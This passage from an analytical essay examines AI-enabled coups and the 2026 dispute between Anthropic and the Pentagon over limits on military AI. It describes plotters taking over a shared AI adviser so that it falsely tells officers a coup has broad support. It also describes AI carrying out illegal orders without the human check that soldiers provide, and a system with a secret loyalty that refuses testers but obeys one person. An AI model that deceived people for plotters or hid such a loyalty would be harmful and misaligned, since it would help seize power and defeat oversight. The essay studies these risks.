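Officers could also benefit from AI by controlling what it tells their colleagues. Forethought imagines an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters take control of it and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Plotters used to seize the radio station for the same purpose, but the adviser would reach every commander individually. This would work best against officers who could not otherwise find out what their colleagues were doing.

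The gradual route may not need the advanced AI that the argument assumes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different political regimes. It finds that features such as overreliance on automation, centralised personal data and weak oversight do not match regime type neatly and do not require especially accurate or advanced systems. An elected leader who merges the tax, police and benefits records could pressure his opponents with fairly ordinary software. To close a legislature against resistance, he would also need people or machines to physically keep it closed.

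If this shift happens, coup statistics could be falsely reassuring. Suppose attempts by officers fall from 4 to 2 per hundred country-years, while self-coup attempts rise from 0.5 to 2, and four-fifths of self-coups succeed in both periods. Successful self-coups would rise from 0.4 to 1.6, but Powell and Thyne's list would show only that coup attempts had halved.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

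In 2026 a contract dispute raised the question of who decides when military AI should refuse. The AI company Anthropic supplied its model Claude to the US Department of War but barred two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that these limits were in the contract and in safeguards built into the models. The Pentagon wanted to use the models "for any lawful purpose".

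The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Amodei (2026) argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons could not match the critical judgement of trained troops. In an interview quoted by Salon (2026), he said that constitutional protections depend on humans in the military who "would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that swarms of autonomous drones might not provide this safeguard. According to The Decoder, his main worry about such weapons in an earlier essay was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". This concern is the first premise of the AI-enabled coups argument, applied to a real contract.

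The Pentagon replied that the law already provides the protection. Under Secretary Emil Michael, quoted by Reason (2026), said that surveillance violating the Fourth Amendment is illegal and that the department would therefore never do it. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

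A rule that allows "any lawful use" of AI is a weak safeguard against a self-coup, because leaders who attempt one usually claim that it is legal. For example, President Yoon declared martial law, a power that South Korea's constitution gives the president. Soldiers who receive such an order can wait, ask questions or move slowly while the courts and the legislature respond, but an AI system that follows its commander's interpretation of the law would carry out the order without questioning or delaying it.

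But the literature on AI-enabled coups also supports the Pentagon's concern. A company that can make a military system refuse an order has power over the armed forces, whatever its reasons. Forethought lists the leaders of AI companies among the most likely plotters. Moving sole control from a president to a chief executive would not solve the problem. A rule that the legislature wrote and several bodies could enforce would be better than sole control by either.

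Neither side accused the other of planning a coup. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. The Washington case may not be over, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

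Human helpers also objected during the dispute. Fortune reports that more than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits on military use of its models. Employees who can object are a check on AI companies as well as on armies, and automating AI research would weaken that check.

### What evidence would favour each answer

Researchers would learn little from a single AI-enabled coup about how often such attempts succeed, but they can still specify in advance what they would expect to see.

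| If AI mainly changes | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Plotters' ability | Attempts involve fewer people, and follow a gain in control over automated forces rather than a new grievance |
| Rulers' ability to stop plots | Closely monitored armies have fewer attempts, although officers' grievances are unchanged |
| Disposition | Attempts increase even where people still do the work, and plotters' private records mention lasting rule, replacement or fear of a rival |
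| Both | Attempts involve fewer people, and plotters accept worse odds than before |

Comparing governments that have more surveillance with those that have less would be misleading, since rulers who fear a coup are likely to buy more of it. Researchers could instead compare two governments that ordered the same system, one of which received it two years late because of a chip shortage. The delay would have nothing to do with either army's loyalty.

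Coup datasets would also have to record how many people took part, who could give orders to automated units, how many people had to approve those orders, and whether any system refused to carry them out.

Independent testers could gather some evidence before any coup attempt by giving military and government AI simulated orders to break the law and recording how often it complies. No one can run this test on a real battalion. A high compliance rate would support the claim that AI removes the check human soldiers provide. A low rate would be less conclusive, because a system with a secret loyalty might refuse every tester and still obey the one person it serves.
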